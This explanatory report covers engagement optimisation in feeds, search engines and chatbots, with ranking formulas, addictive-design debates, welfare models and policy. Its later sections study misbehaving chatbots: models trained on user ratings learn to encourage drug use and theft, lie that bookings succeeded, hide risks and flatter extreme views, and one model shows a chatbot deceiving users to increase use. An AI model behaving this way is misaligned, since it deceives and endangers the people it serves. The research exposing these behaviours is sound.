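# Engagement optimisation in feeds, search and chatbots, and the harms of emotional manipulation

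## How engagement-funded products work and what counts as manipulation

Many of the most widely used digital products are free. Social media feeds, video platforms, search engines and a growing number of chatbots earn some or all of their income from advertising. This gives companies a commercial reason to raise engagement, meaning measurable use of a product, such as clicks, watch time, replies, messages sent or return visits. Critics hold that this incentive leads companies to build products that exploit users' emotions and habits, and that this harms some users' mental health. Defenders answer that people spend time on things they like. Judging the dispute requires a rough understanding of how the products work and a definition of manipulation narrow enough to exclude ordinary persuasion and enjoyment.

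### From advertising revenue to design decisions

A company that runs a feed sells advertising space between the items its users came to see. Its revenue is roughly the minutes people spend on the feed, times the advertisements per minute, times the average price of an advertisement. Competition among advertisers largely sets the price, and users tolerate only so many advertisements per minute, so the remaining way to raise revenue is to increase the minutes. Longer use also earns money indirectly, through data. Verfassungsblog's *Towards a Legal Concept of Digital Well-Being* (2026), a legal commentary, describes a loop in which people who stay longer leave more data behind, the company sells more advertisements, and the data improve the recommender system, the software that chooses and orders the items each user sees.

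Product teams apply this arithmetic to individual features through routine testing. A team with an idea, say a larger preview picture, gives the new version to a random sample of users and compares their engagement with everyone else's. If engagement is higher with the new version, the team keeps the change. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report by academics and industry veterans, describes how companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, and how investors reward companies that can deliver large audiences to advertisers. Nobody involved has to wish users ill. Teams test hundreds of small changes this way and keep the ones that raise engagement, whatever the reason.

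A two-week experiment is too short to show whether people will come to resent a design change they enjoyed at first. Moehring and colleagues therefore want platforms to run "holdout" experiments, in which some users go without design changes for 12 months or more, and to publish the results. They also want companies to disclose the metrics they use to judge their product teams.

*ADDICT* (Wiesböck, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study published by the Vienna Chamber of Labour, goes further and describes addictive use as a business strategy. The incentive alone does not establish that. Tests that keep whatever raises use would also keep a page that loads faster or a recommender that finds better recipes. Good products and exploitative ones can both score well on an engagement metric, so the metric cannot be used to distinguish them.

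### How a feed ranks posts

A large platform has far more posts available than anyone could read, so the recommender first narrows them to a set of plausible candidates. For each candidate, statistical models trained on past behaviour then estimate the probability that this user will take various actions: like the post, share it, reply to it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. The total is the ranking score, and the post with the highest score usually goes on top:

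score = (weight on likes × probability of a like) + (weight on shares × probability of a share) + (weight on replies × probability of a reply)

The probabilities are predictions, but people in the company choose the weights. Companies rarely publish their weights, although leaked documents have exposed some of Facebook's.

Suppose a user could see either of two posts, one explaining how to claim a refund for a cancelled train and the other insulting the people of the user's home town. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

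| | Refund guide | Insulting post |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Probability of a share | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Score with weights of 1 (like), 2 (share), 1 (reply) | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Score with weights of 1 (like), 2 (share), 5 (reply) | 0.35 | 0.64 |

With a weight of 1 on replies, the refund guide scores higher than the insult. The order flips once the weight passes about 1.8, and at 5 the insult scores much higher. The posts, the predictions and the user are the same in each case. A team might have raised the weight for a decent reason, for example because replies look like conversation and conversation seems better than silent scrolling. But nothing in the formula refers to anger, and it counts a furious reply the same as a grateful one.

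Adding another prediction to the score can correct the ranking. Suppose the platform also predicts whether the user would say in a survey that the post was worth their time, with a probability of 0.6 for the guide and 0.2 for the insult. Giving that prediction a weight of 1 raises the scores to 0.95 and 0.84, and the guide returns to the top. Moehring and colleagues favour this kind of correction. They separate weak signals of what a user values, such as clicks, likes and passive scrolling, from stronger and less ambiguous ones, such as survey answers, purchases and long comments. Long comments are the doubtful item on that list. The effort of writing one shows that the user cared about the post, but people also write at length to those who have enraged them.

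Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described a real pattern of this sort in a 2018 note that Moehring and colleagues quote. As content gets closer to what Facebook's rules forbid, people engage with it more on average, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Zuckerberg called the pattern natural, but Moehring and colleagues reject the word because the recommender shapes what people engage with and creators adapt their posts to whatever the ranking rewards. Both views may be partly right. People may well have some existing appetite for shocking content, and a company still chooses how much weight to give that appetite.

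### What search engines and chatbots gain from longer use

Products that earn money by the click have a different incentive. A search engine shows advertisements next to the results for a query, and the advertiser typically pays only if someone clicks. A person who searches for an emergency plumber, clicks on a sponsored placement (an item that appears, or appears higher, because an advertiser paid) and leaves within ten seconds earns the company more than a person who reads unpaid results for half an hour. The company therefore has more to gain from making an advertisement look like an answer than from prolonging a session. It also gains from return visits and from queries that signal a purchase.

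Chatbots funded by subscriptions differ even more from feeds. A subscriber pays the same monthly fee for ten messages or a thousand, and the company pays for the computing power each message uses, so within any one month heavy users are less profitable. But the company needs subscribers to renew. People probably renew the products they use often, and may be slower to cancel one they have grown fond of, so the company has an interest in habit and attachment even where it has none in how long people spend using the product. The European Parliament's resolution *Addictive design of online services and consumer protection* (2023) also contrasts services that run on advertising and data with those that charge a subscription. The contrast is weakening for chatbots now that OpenAI sells advertising in ChatGPT, because each further message from a user who sees advertisements is another opportunity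 to show one.

Products that earn revenue in different ways still use similar designs. The 5Rights Foundation, a British group that campaigns for children's rights online, examined nine apps, including TikTok, ChatGPT, Google Gemini and several games. It found designs familiar from social media in games and AI apps as well, according to *Social media's 'harmful' designs to hook children also found in online games* (Murphy, 2026).

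### Addictive design and the psychology behind it

Addictive design means features that encourage excessive or compulsive use. *Addictive online design* (2026), a review by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house scientific service, describes the aim of such design as "captivating attention and maximising user engagement". The review links the business model to the features, their psychological mechanisms and, finally, the risks for wellbeing. The Joint Research Centre is cautious about the outcomes, referring to problematic use that "might result" and to potential risks.

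Infinite scroll loads new items before the user reaches the bottom of the page, and autoplay starts the next video without a tap. The proposed mechanism is the loss of stopping cues, such as the end of a page or an episode, when people ask themselves whether to go on. A continuous flow leaves fewer of these moments, according to *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, a think-tank analysis from the Centre for Future Generations. Autoplay also means that people have to act to stop watching rather than to continue.

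Push notifications bring people back after they have left a product. Isola's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* distinguishes features that start a new session, as notifications do, from features that prolong the current one. People attend almost automatically to novelty and to anything that concerns their social standing, and a notification often offers both. The Centre for Future Generations cites fairly direct evidence of this effect on attention, from experiments in which even brief notifications interrupted people's tasks and worsened their performance. Those experiments show distraction, which is much weaker than compulsion.

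The comparison between feeds and slot machines rests on variable rewards. Behavioural research has found that unpredictable rewards build habits especially well. Most visits to a feed turn up little of interest, a few turn up something delightful, and the user can only find out by looking. Natasha Schüll, an anthropologist known for her work on machine gambling, makes this argument in *Is social media addictive by design and can you beat the algorithm* (Desmarais, 2026), and adds the rapid feedback of likes. Casinos set payout schedules deliberately, but a feed's rewards vary without a schedule because posts differ in quality and friends respond at unpredictable times. The resemblance to gambling could therefore arise without anyone designing it, though a company can strengthen it, for instance by holding back likes and delivering them in batches.

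Streaks, which count the consecutive days someone has used an app, exploit a different weakness, people's dislike of losing what they have built up. Someone with a 200-day streak has a reason to open the app the next day even when they want nothing from it. Points for activity have a similar effect. Personalisation makes all these features more effective. Every click and pause refines the profile that the recommender uses to pick the next item, so the notification is about a friend who is likely to interest the user and the next video suits the time of day.

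Chatbots have their own engagement features. Suggested prompts and follow-up questions save users from thinking of what to type next, and people tend to choose the easiest option. Human-like cues trigger social instincts. The Centre for Future Generations reports that first-person pronouns and phrases such as "I am here for you" increase users' trust, that speech strengthens the effect, and that people keep responding socially even when they know they are talking to a machine. Memory of earlier conversations lets the chatbot adapt its tone to each user.

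For *The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024) posed as a teenager on all the platforms that EU law classes as very large. They catalogued 63 designs for extending use and sorted them into four strategies: pressuring, enticing, trapping and lulling. Their audit shows that these designs are present on the platforms, but it does not measure how any of them affects teenagers.

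Most of the dispute is about that gap. Flayelle, King, Maurage and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on design features that may weaken users' control, and called the field important but underdeveloped. They also note that the World Health Organization's classification of diseases recognises gaming disorder, while other problematic online behaviours remain candidates for recognition. Sinders and Gad el Rab (2026) acknowledge in *Exploratory study of Addicting Design* that "digital addiction" has no agreed definition. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, bases its objection to the EU's plans on this. ITIF (2026) called addictive design a "made-up category" that confuses addiction with attention, and asked whether a definition based on "excessive" use would also cover books and television.

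The point about diagnosis is sound, but it settles less than ITIF suggests, because a feature can make people lose sleep they wanted without giving anyone a psychiatric disorder. The question about books is harder to answer because "excessive" needs a standard. The most defensible one is probably the user's own, by which use is excessive when the person would, on reflection, want less of it and has trouble cutting down. Reading a novel until three in the morning may sometimes meet that standard too, although publishers don't keep adjusting a book to hold each reader's attention. The Spanish regulators AEPD and CNMC look at the maker's purpose instead. Their *Addictive Design and Digital Platforms* distinguishes a product that happens to be engaging from one whose objective is engagement.

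Users' reports do not resolve the matter. *Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction* (Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra, 2025) surveyed 3,252 consumers in Germany, most of whom reported that such designs had no noticeable effect on their behaviour. The effects may be small for most people, but a survey can only record effects that people notice, and they do not notice when a stopping cue is missing.

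Addictive design overlaps with the broader idea of a dark pattern, an interface that deceives or pressures people into choices they would not otherwise make. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) gives the example of a false claim that a product is almost sold out. *Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs* treats addictive designs as a subset of dark patterns. They fit the definition only loosely, since an endless feed makes no false statement and often involves no identifiable choice. European legislators seem to see the need for a separate term. Two recent Commission proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use "addictive design" in their operative provisions, according to Fernandes and Palumbo's *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (2026).

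### Four criteria for manipulation

A feature can be habit-forming without being manipulative, and manipulation can occur in a single message that forms no habit. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews the definitions of manipulation that philosophers and computer scientists have proposed, and finds that they depend on incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The definitions differ in which of these they require, and the paper does not claim that one combination is correct.

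A system has an incentive to change a person's behaviour, beliefs, preferences or mood when doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. To look for such incentives, researchers draw a causal influence diagram, a chart of what affects what. Arrows run from the system's action (which post to show) to the user's state, and from the user's state to the reward (a click, a minute watched). If a path from action to reward passes through the user's state, the system has an incentive to control that state. A recommender that maximises only the next click has little to gain from changing the user. As Carroll and colleagues put it, no system can make a user addicted in a single step. A recommender that maximises the sum of clicks over many months can gain by showing posts today that make the user more inclined to click later.

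A system may have too little data or capacity to exploit an incentive, so the criterion of intent picks out systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when an observer can best understand its behaviour as part of a reasoning or planning process aimed at some objective, rather than as an accident. This does not imply that software has a mind. One formal version, by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, requires that the system performed the action, that it had alternatives, and that none of them had a better expected result according to the system's own model of the world and measure of success. This test is hard to apply to a language model, whose model of the world, if it has one, is hard to find among billions of numbers. A more practical approach is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts in ways that preserve its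 influence over a person. If it does, the behaviour is unlikely to be accidental.

Manipulation differs from persuasion mainly in its covertness, the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Someone listening to a campaign speech generally knows that the speaker wants their vote, and can argue back or leave. People cannot consent to or resist an influence they do not know about. Awareness is hard to measure, however, because people misunderstand how feeds work, and asking whether a system changed their behaviour nudges them towards saying yes.

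Harm seems the most obvious requirement for manipulation, but it is also the most problematic. Carroll and colleagues discuss one definition, under which an action harms someone if they would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Comparing users with their earlier selves is not enough, because people change anyway, often for the better, as when a news feed corrects a false belief. Some influence also bypasses deliberation but does good. For example, far more people register as organ donors when registration is the default, largely because changing a default takes effort. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on whether overriding someone's deliberation is itself a harm, and philosophers disagree about this.

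Emotional manipulation is influence that works through a user's feelings, bypasses their considered judgement and serves someone else's aim. All three parts are necessary. A sad film works through feelings, but it isn't manipulative, because its audience bought tickets to be moved. Carroll and colleagues note that a rival definition, based on bypassed deliberation, faulty mental states and later repercussions, might wrongly count such stories as manipulation.

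The same parts separate manipulation from giving people what they like. A feed has an incentive to show gardening videos to a keen gardener, who may not know how the ranking works. But if the gardener would be content to have the whole mechanism explained and would still watch the videos, the influence does not depend on bypassing their judgement. The insulting post in the worked example is less clear. The ranking formula creates an incentive to show it, and the user probably does not know that replies count five times as much as likes. Whether the user is worse off depends on what they would otherwise have read. Intent is doubtful, because the formula only predicts whether the user will reply. A definition that requires intent would therefore not count this as manipulation, but one based on effects might.

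### Manipulation that nobody planned

The question of intent matters because engineers seldom set out to exploit a particular weakness. Carroll and colleagues describe two ways a system can come to exploit one anyway. A language model trained on internet text imitates what people wrote there, including their flattery, guilt-tripping and threats. Any system that optimises human feedback, whether clicks, watch time or approval, may also score higher by manipulating people than by serving them.

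Their example of the second route is a long video series. People who have put hours into something tend to continue so that those hours aren't wasted, which is called the sunk cost fallacy. A recommender trained to maximise watch time might have data on many users who watched the first three parts of a twelve-part series and then the remaining nine, some gladly and others only because they had come so far. The data would record how long they watched but not why. Training would raise the predicted watch time for part one, so the recommender would show it to more people, and some of them would keep watching only because of the time they had already spent. This would happen even though no engineer had written the sunk cost fallacy into the code.

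The company's own testing can have the same effect over a longer period. Even if a ranking formula is based only on the next reply, the company compares versions by how often people return and keeps the winners. This selection can introduce planning that the software itself lacks, although each person involved sees only a metric rise. Carroll and colleagues insist that none of this excuses the designers, who remain responsible for the safety of what they build.

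The problem is difficult to demonstrate from outside because studying how a live recommender affects its users generally requires permission from the company that owns the system and the data. Carroll and colleagues observe that companies rarely grant this permission for research that might damage their reputation.

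## Formal models of engagement and user welfare

Outsiders can rarely experiment on a live recommender, so researchers often use formal models instead. They make assumptions about how users choose and what a company maximises, then derive the consequences. The models in this section show how it can be wrong to infer what users value from what they choose. Economists usually make this inference, an approach called revealed preference. If it is right, a company that maximises engagement also serves its users, because nobody would stay for another video that wasn't worth the time.

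### When time spent stops measuring value

Suppose that after each item, a user continues to another with probability p, purely on impulse. The average session is then 1/(1 − p) items long. The net value of an item is what it is worth to the user on reflection minus what the same time would have been worth elsewhere. Welfare is the sum of these net values.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of continuing (p) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
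| Average session, in items | 10 | 2 |
| Net value per item | −0.1 | +0.5 |
| Welfare per session | −1 | +1 |

A company that compares the feeds by session length picks A, which gets five times the engagement and leaves its users worse off.

The example does not explain why anyone would open feed A a second time. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, deal with this by splitting the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item just seen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the feed at all, and it knows how easily the user gets stuck there. Its judgement counts as the user's real interest. The model has four quantities:

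- p, or "moreishness", is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive self.
- q, or span, is the probability after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- v̄ is the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- W is the value of spending the same time off the platform.

A session has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of these yields v̄ − W. After that the user gets nothing more from the feed but cannot leave until an item fails to trigger the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. Adding the phases together gives:

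expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If expected welfare is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero. In this example, v̄ = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.5, and the company raises p while everything else stays the same.

| Moreishness (p) | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

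Engagement doubles while welfare falls to zero, and then the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only p varies, the level of moreishness that maximises engagement leaves the user with exactly zero welfare. The company would see engagement rise steadily until users abruptly went "cold turkey". Users' welfare never falls below zero in this model because they foresee what they will lose by visiting. Feed A requires users who underestimate how long they will stay, or who arrive without having decided to, for instance through a video embedded on another site.

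Kleinberg and colleagues assume a company that wants its users to be happy but can observe only their behaviour. Such a company may keep giving users more of what they consume, even when it doesn't make them happy. Changing how the company earns its money would therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

Maximising engagement still comes close to maximising welfare when nothing on the platform is very moreish and all items have about the same value. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the most engaging content can differ from the best content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's interest for longer while being worth less per item, like a long series of instructional videos when one short video would do. When every item is worth 2 and p never exceeds 0.1, their formula limits the welfare loss to about 0.22. If p can reach 0.5, the limit rises to 2, which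 is too high to guarantee anything in the example above.

Moreishness is not always bad, because content that appeals to impulse may also be better. Suppose v̄ rises with p, from 2 when p is zero towards 4 as p approaches 1. Welfare then rises from 2 to a peak of 3 at p = 0.5, before falling to zero at about p = 0.84, where engagement is highest. A rule against all moreish content would keep these users' welfare at 2, a third below the peak.

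Kleinberg and colleagues are mostly concerned with how long people stay. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, which appeared at a conference in 2025, ask what people pick. Each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user really wants from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the option with the highest score:

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

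Here λ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the user gives to enrichment. Anwar and colleagues assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something afterwards than when they choose it, because rating involves more reflection. In this model a single tempting item can keep the user from choosing anything better, including whatever they would have done off the platform, whereas in standard theory an extra option cannot hurt because the user can ignore it. The best recommender therefore takes account of what the user would otherwise do. If a student is putting off revising for an exam, it should show something dull enough that they go back to revising.

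Anwar and colleagues tested this recommender on 1,000 simulated users and found that it produced more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks or ratings. This was expected, because the simulated users behaved as the model assumes. A second test used real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but Anwar and colleagues had to simulate the clicks. A more informative result was that the click-based recommender did better than the ratings-based one when the alternatives off the platform were worse than what the platform offered. For example, a cat video is not very enriching, but it may keep someone from gambling. The harm done by an engaging feed therefore depends partly on what users would otherwise be doing.

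### Gaining engagement by changing the user

The models described so far treat people's preferences as fixed. A recommender that is rewarded over many months can also increase its reward by shifting those preferences towards whatever is easy to satisfy. Two earlier papers studied this incentive in simulations.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, start with a news recommender judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because its predictions improve or because its readers become more predictable. They call the second route auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's input data that the system itself causes. Such shifts can be welcome, as when a collision alarm reduces collisions. They worry that a system might exploit such shifts when its designers assumed it could not.

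Krueger and colleagues had a program play a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The program was trained only on the current round's score, so it had no incentive to cooperate, and under ordinary training it almost never did. They then added an outer loop, similar to companies' routine product testing, that trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth. Many programs then cooperated, even though the reward had not changed.

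Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a simple simulated news service. Seeing an article always increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw came back less often, so some drift was inevitable. But the outer loop made readers' interests change faster and further, and among the more accurate recommenders it produced more drift for the same accuracy. They also tried rotating recommenders between groups of users, so that none could benefit from changing its own group. This worked in the game but not in the news service.

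In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how much such drift might harm users. Their simulated users gradually adapted their tastes to what they expected to see. Users with some tastes chose more predictably than others, which made them easier to engage. The study compared three recommenders. The first maximised engagement at each step, the second maximised total engagement over time, and the third did the same as the second but with a penalty for shifting users' tastes. The table shows the engagement each achieved, then the value of the same items judged by the tastes users began with and by the tastes they would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

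| Recommender | Engagement | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender gained 31% more engagement than the short-horizon one by showing items that the original users would have found worthless. The penalty reversed this but reduced engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that reduction slight, though a company that depends on advertising might consider it large.

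Original tastes are a questionable standard, because someone who has come to love opera has not been harmed. The comparison with random recommendations is meant to allow for such natural change, and the long-horizon recommender does even worse on that comparison. The more serious limitation is that Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which the recommender would act on its incentive, and they say not every real setting will be like this. The incentive also exists outside feeds. In simulations, chatbots trained on user ratings have learned to target vulnerable users.

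### A chatbot firm that sells advertising and subscriptions

Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), in *Monetizing Intelligence*, model a firm closer to today's chatbot companies. It is a monopolist that offers a menu of plans and commits to it. Each plan combines a quality of service, an ad load between 0 and 1, and a price. Better answers cost more to produce, and advertising makes them less useful:

useful quality = supplied quality × (1 − δ × ad load)

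Here δ is the share of quality lost at the full ad load. Quality might fall because a sponsor's product displaces a more suitable one, or because users trust the answers less and hold back information. The firm earns money from every advertisement, and more when the service is better, on the assumption that a more capable chatbot matches advertisements to users more accurately. Users differ in how much they value quality, and the firm cannot tell which users value it more. If a cheap plan is too good, premium customers will switch to it.

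Ji and colleagues derive the most profitable menu. The table applies their formulas to one of their examples, in which the full ad load reduces quality by 60%, and compares the result with that of a firm that sells only subscriptions.

| Users, from those who value quality least | What they get | Effect of adding advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Full ad load, almost no useful service, free | None |
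| Next 42% | Full ad load, better service than before | Better off |
| Next 18% | Some advertising, lower quality than before | Worse off |
| Top 15% | No advertising, same quality, higher price | Worse off |

A firm that sold only subscriptions would offer nothing useful to the bottom half, so a quarter of all users get a useful service only because of advertising. The top group sees no advertisements but still loses. The middle plans have become worse, so premium customers are less tempted to switch down and the firm can charge them more.

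These results complicate the case for banning advertising in chatbots. In another of Ji and colleagues' examples, total consumer benefit is 0.032 with no limit on advertising, 0.042 under a ban and 0.049 when the ad load is capped at 78% of the maximum. A moderate cap limits the damage to answers while preserving some of the revenue that pays for them. This ranking does not hold for all parameter values. Where some users receive no useful service, a cap slightly below the unrestricted ad load makes consumers worse off overall. Ji and colleagues also predict that cheaper computing will raise quality and reduce ad loads, though total advertising revenue may grow because each remaining advertisement is worth more.

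The model leaves out the concerns of the previous two sections, because its users have no impulsive self and their tastes never change. It assumes that users pick the plan that suits them best and can always leave, so none of them can end up worse off than without the chatbot. The model describes prices and quality, and it cannot show whether advertising encourages manipulation.

*Sweet Little Lies* (2026) directly models deception by an emotional-support chatbot that gains whenever someone uses it. Suppose a user is in a bad emotional state 30% of the time, and finds the chatbot worth using only when the chance of this is at least 60%. With no further information, the user never opens it. The chatbot gains most by telling the user they are in a bad state whenever they are, and also on about 29% of the occasions when they are fine. The chance that a warning is true is then 60%, just enough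 for the user to act on it, and use rises from zero to half of all occasions.

Whether the deception counts as harmful depends on what it is compared with. The user's average payoff is 0.42 with or without the chatbot, so on average the deception does no harm compared with never using the chatbot. But with the same payoffs, an honest chatbot that gave the warning only when it was true would leave the user with 0.54.

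### The long-run retention objection

A natural objection to all these models is that companies want to keep users for years, and people who feel exploited eventually leave. Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral researcher at Cornell who studies harmful recommendations, accepts much of this. Interviewed in *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025), she says platforms want users to have a good experience "because if they are happy, they will come back tomorrow". She blames the harm on crude measurement. While she was struggling with an eating disorder, she kept getting videos about food and exercise because the recommender could not distinguish obsession from enjoyment.

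Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) model advertising in chatbots and AI search in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*. In their model, each answer without advertising makes a user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe, while each advertisement makes them more likely to leave for good. The company does best by showing an advertisement only when it brings in more than the long-run value of an answer without one. Competition pushes the company further towards answers without advertising. In their simulations, companies that advertised heavily earned more at first but lost users, and switching to lighter advertising later did not fully repair the damage.

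The two-selves model also gives the objection some support. The reflective self decides whether to visit, so the number of visitors provides information that session length does not. Longer sessions among fewer visitors are a sign of moreish content. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that some researchers have therefore proposed measuring what users gain by their probability of returning instead of by time spent. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) similarly reports, using data from working platforms, that saving items and exploring them in depth predicted long-term retention, whereas heavy shallow browsing was often a misleading sign.

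The objection therefore holds when dissatisfied users can leave, do leave, and the company notices in time. Each of these conditions can fail.

Users who are locked in stay however many advertisements they see. If they also have no prospect of subscribing, the platform's best policy in Zhang and colleagues' model is to choose whatever earns more on each query. A social network that all of someone's friends use is closer to this case than a search engine whose users can easily switch to a rival.

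Habit undermines the second condition. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people may return out of habit or compulsion, or because they have no alternative. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users do not form habits, and their reflective self always decides whether to visit. A model of addiction lacks that safeguard. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) presents a simulator intended to help reduce addiction to short videos, but acknowledges that companies could use the same mechanisms for growth. Because repetitive content tires people, a company could vary the videos just enough to keep users from burning out. Its retention would be excellent even though its users might wish they watched less.

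The third condition can fail because product tests are short. After a design change, some users leave and others arrive, and the mix takes time to settle. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows that a change that does long-term damage can look beneficial in a test that ends before the mix has settled. Better measures exist but are hard to use at scale. At a workshop described in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), academics and staff from seven large platforms concluded that signals other than engagement could benefit both companies and society, but that a lack of good data was a serious barrier.

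Optimising for years instead of minutes would correct the mistake in the two-selves model, where a company chases long sessions until its users quit. But it might also give the company more reason to change users' tastes, since the long horizon is what made this worthwhile in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. Retention protects users only to the extent that their decision to return still matches what they would want on reflection.

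### How large the effect is

All these results depend on numbers that the modellers chose. In the two-selves example with q at 0.5, a p of 0.1 describes a feed that serves people well, while a p of 0.6 describes one where about 43% of the average session is unwanted. The mathematics doesn't establish which value is closer to a real feed, or how many real users resemble the modelled ones. The simulations of changing tastes have the same limitation, and Carroll and colleagues noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much such undesirable influence occurs in practice.

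In the two-selves model, users want 1/(1 − q) items and consume p/(1 − p) more than that, so the gap between the time people want to spend and the time they do spend gives an estimate of p. For example, someone who wanted two videos and watched three has a p of 0.5. Randomised experiments on social media use have since measured self-control problems of this kind.

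## Simulations of chatbots trained on user ratings

The simulated recommenders described above could influence people only by choosing which items to show them. A chatbot writes its own replies, which gives it many more ways to please someone, including harmful ones. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is a study of what a chatbot learns when it is rewarded for its users' approval. A revised version appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2025.

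User-feedback training means training a chatbot to earn approval from its own users, such as thumbs-up ratings. AI companies have more often paid annotators to judge a chatbot's answers. Ratings from users are free, and optimising for them may increase use of the product and help the chatbot adapt to each person. Williams and colleagues note that some companies already train this way, including Chai Research, which makes a companion chatbot app and has described training its chatbots for engagement with millions of users. The researchers warn that some users are gameable, meaning that a chatbot can get positive feedback from them by harmful means.

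### The training loop

The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote about 128,000 opening situations, each with a message from a fictional user. Every round of training then went as follows:

1. The chatbot replied to a fresh sample of these users, in conversations of one or two exchanges.
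2. A second language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions described what the user wanted to hear.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations received a thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs down. The rest played no part in training.
4. A method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization adjusted the chatbot, making replies with a thumbs up more likely and replies with a thumbs down less likely. The method suits real products because it needs only separate good and bad examples, whereas the usual methods need two answers to the same question.
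5. The adjusted chatbot went back to the first step, and the rounds continued until ratings stopped rising.

The chatbot's replies varied at random, and training reinforced the ones that rated well, much as product teams keep whichever version of a feed raises engagement. Nobody told the chatbot to do harm or suggested tactics to it. Early runs with a different training method gave similar results, though more slowly. This fits Williams and colleagues' view that the harmful behaviour comes from imperfect feedback and not from one particular algorithm.

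### What the chatbot learned in four settings

Williams and colleagues trained a separate chatbot for each of four settings. At first they assumed that every user was gameable.

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants approval for drug use, gambling, theft, violence or a similar problem | To encourage it | 4.30 | 8.61 |
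| Booking help | The booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see this | To claim success or steer the user away from booking | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on a risky action | The user is unsure whether to do something harmful | To leave out the risks | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Political questions | The question reveals the user's ideology | To agree, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one therapy conversation, a chef who had survived a heroin overdose was considering taking a small amount before a food critic's visit, and the trained chatbot called this a great idea. In another, it told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that stealing medication to sell was only borrowing, and advised her how to avoid detection.

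Only the setting where users sought advice on a risky action tracked what they did next. After the chatbot's first reply, another model, GPT-4o-mini, estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and the software used that probability to choose the outcome at random. Users who went ahead always reported a good experience, which tended to raise their later ratings. For example, a transplant patient asked about skipping a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection. The chatbot replied that one missed dose would hardly matter, and when the patient reported skipping it, the chatbot replied with delight. Williams and colleagues report that training greatly increased how often simulated users took the harmful action, but they show the increase only in a plot and don't give a figure.

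These users were programs, and the harmful action was a line of text saying that one of them had acted, so the study did not measure real drug use. It shows that training on ratings can produce a chatbot that encourages drug use, but not how many people would follow the encouragement. Other evidence is needed to establish whether chatbots have contributed to real harm, such as the reported overdose death discussed later.

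Some of the behaviour the chatbots learned carried over to settings they had not trained on. The chatbot trained only to give advice on risky actions averaged 7.68 in booking help, compared with 2.91 for the original model, because it had also started to lie about bookings. The therapy chatbot scored 9.56 on political questions, almost as high as the chatbot trained on them did.

### Why training singles out a minority

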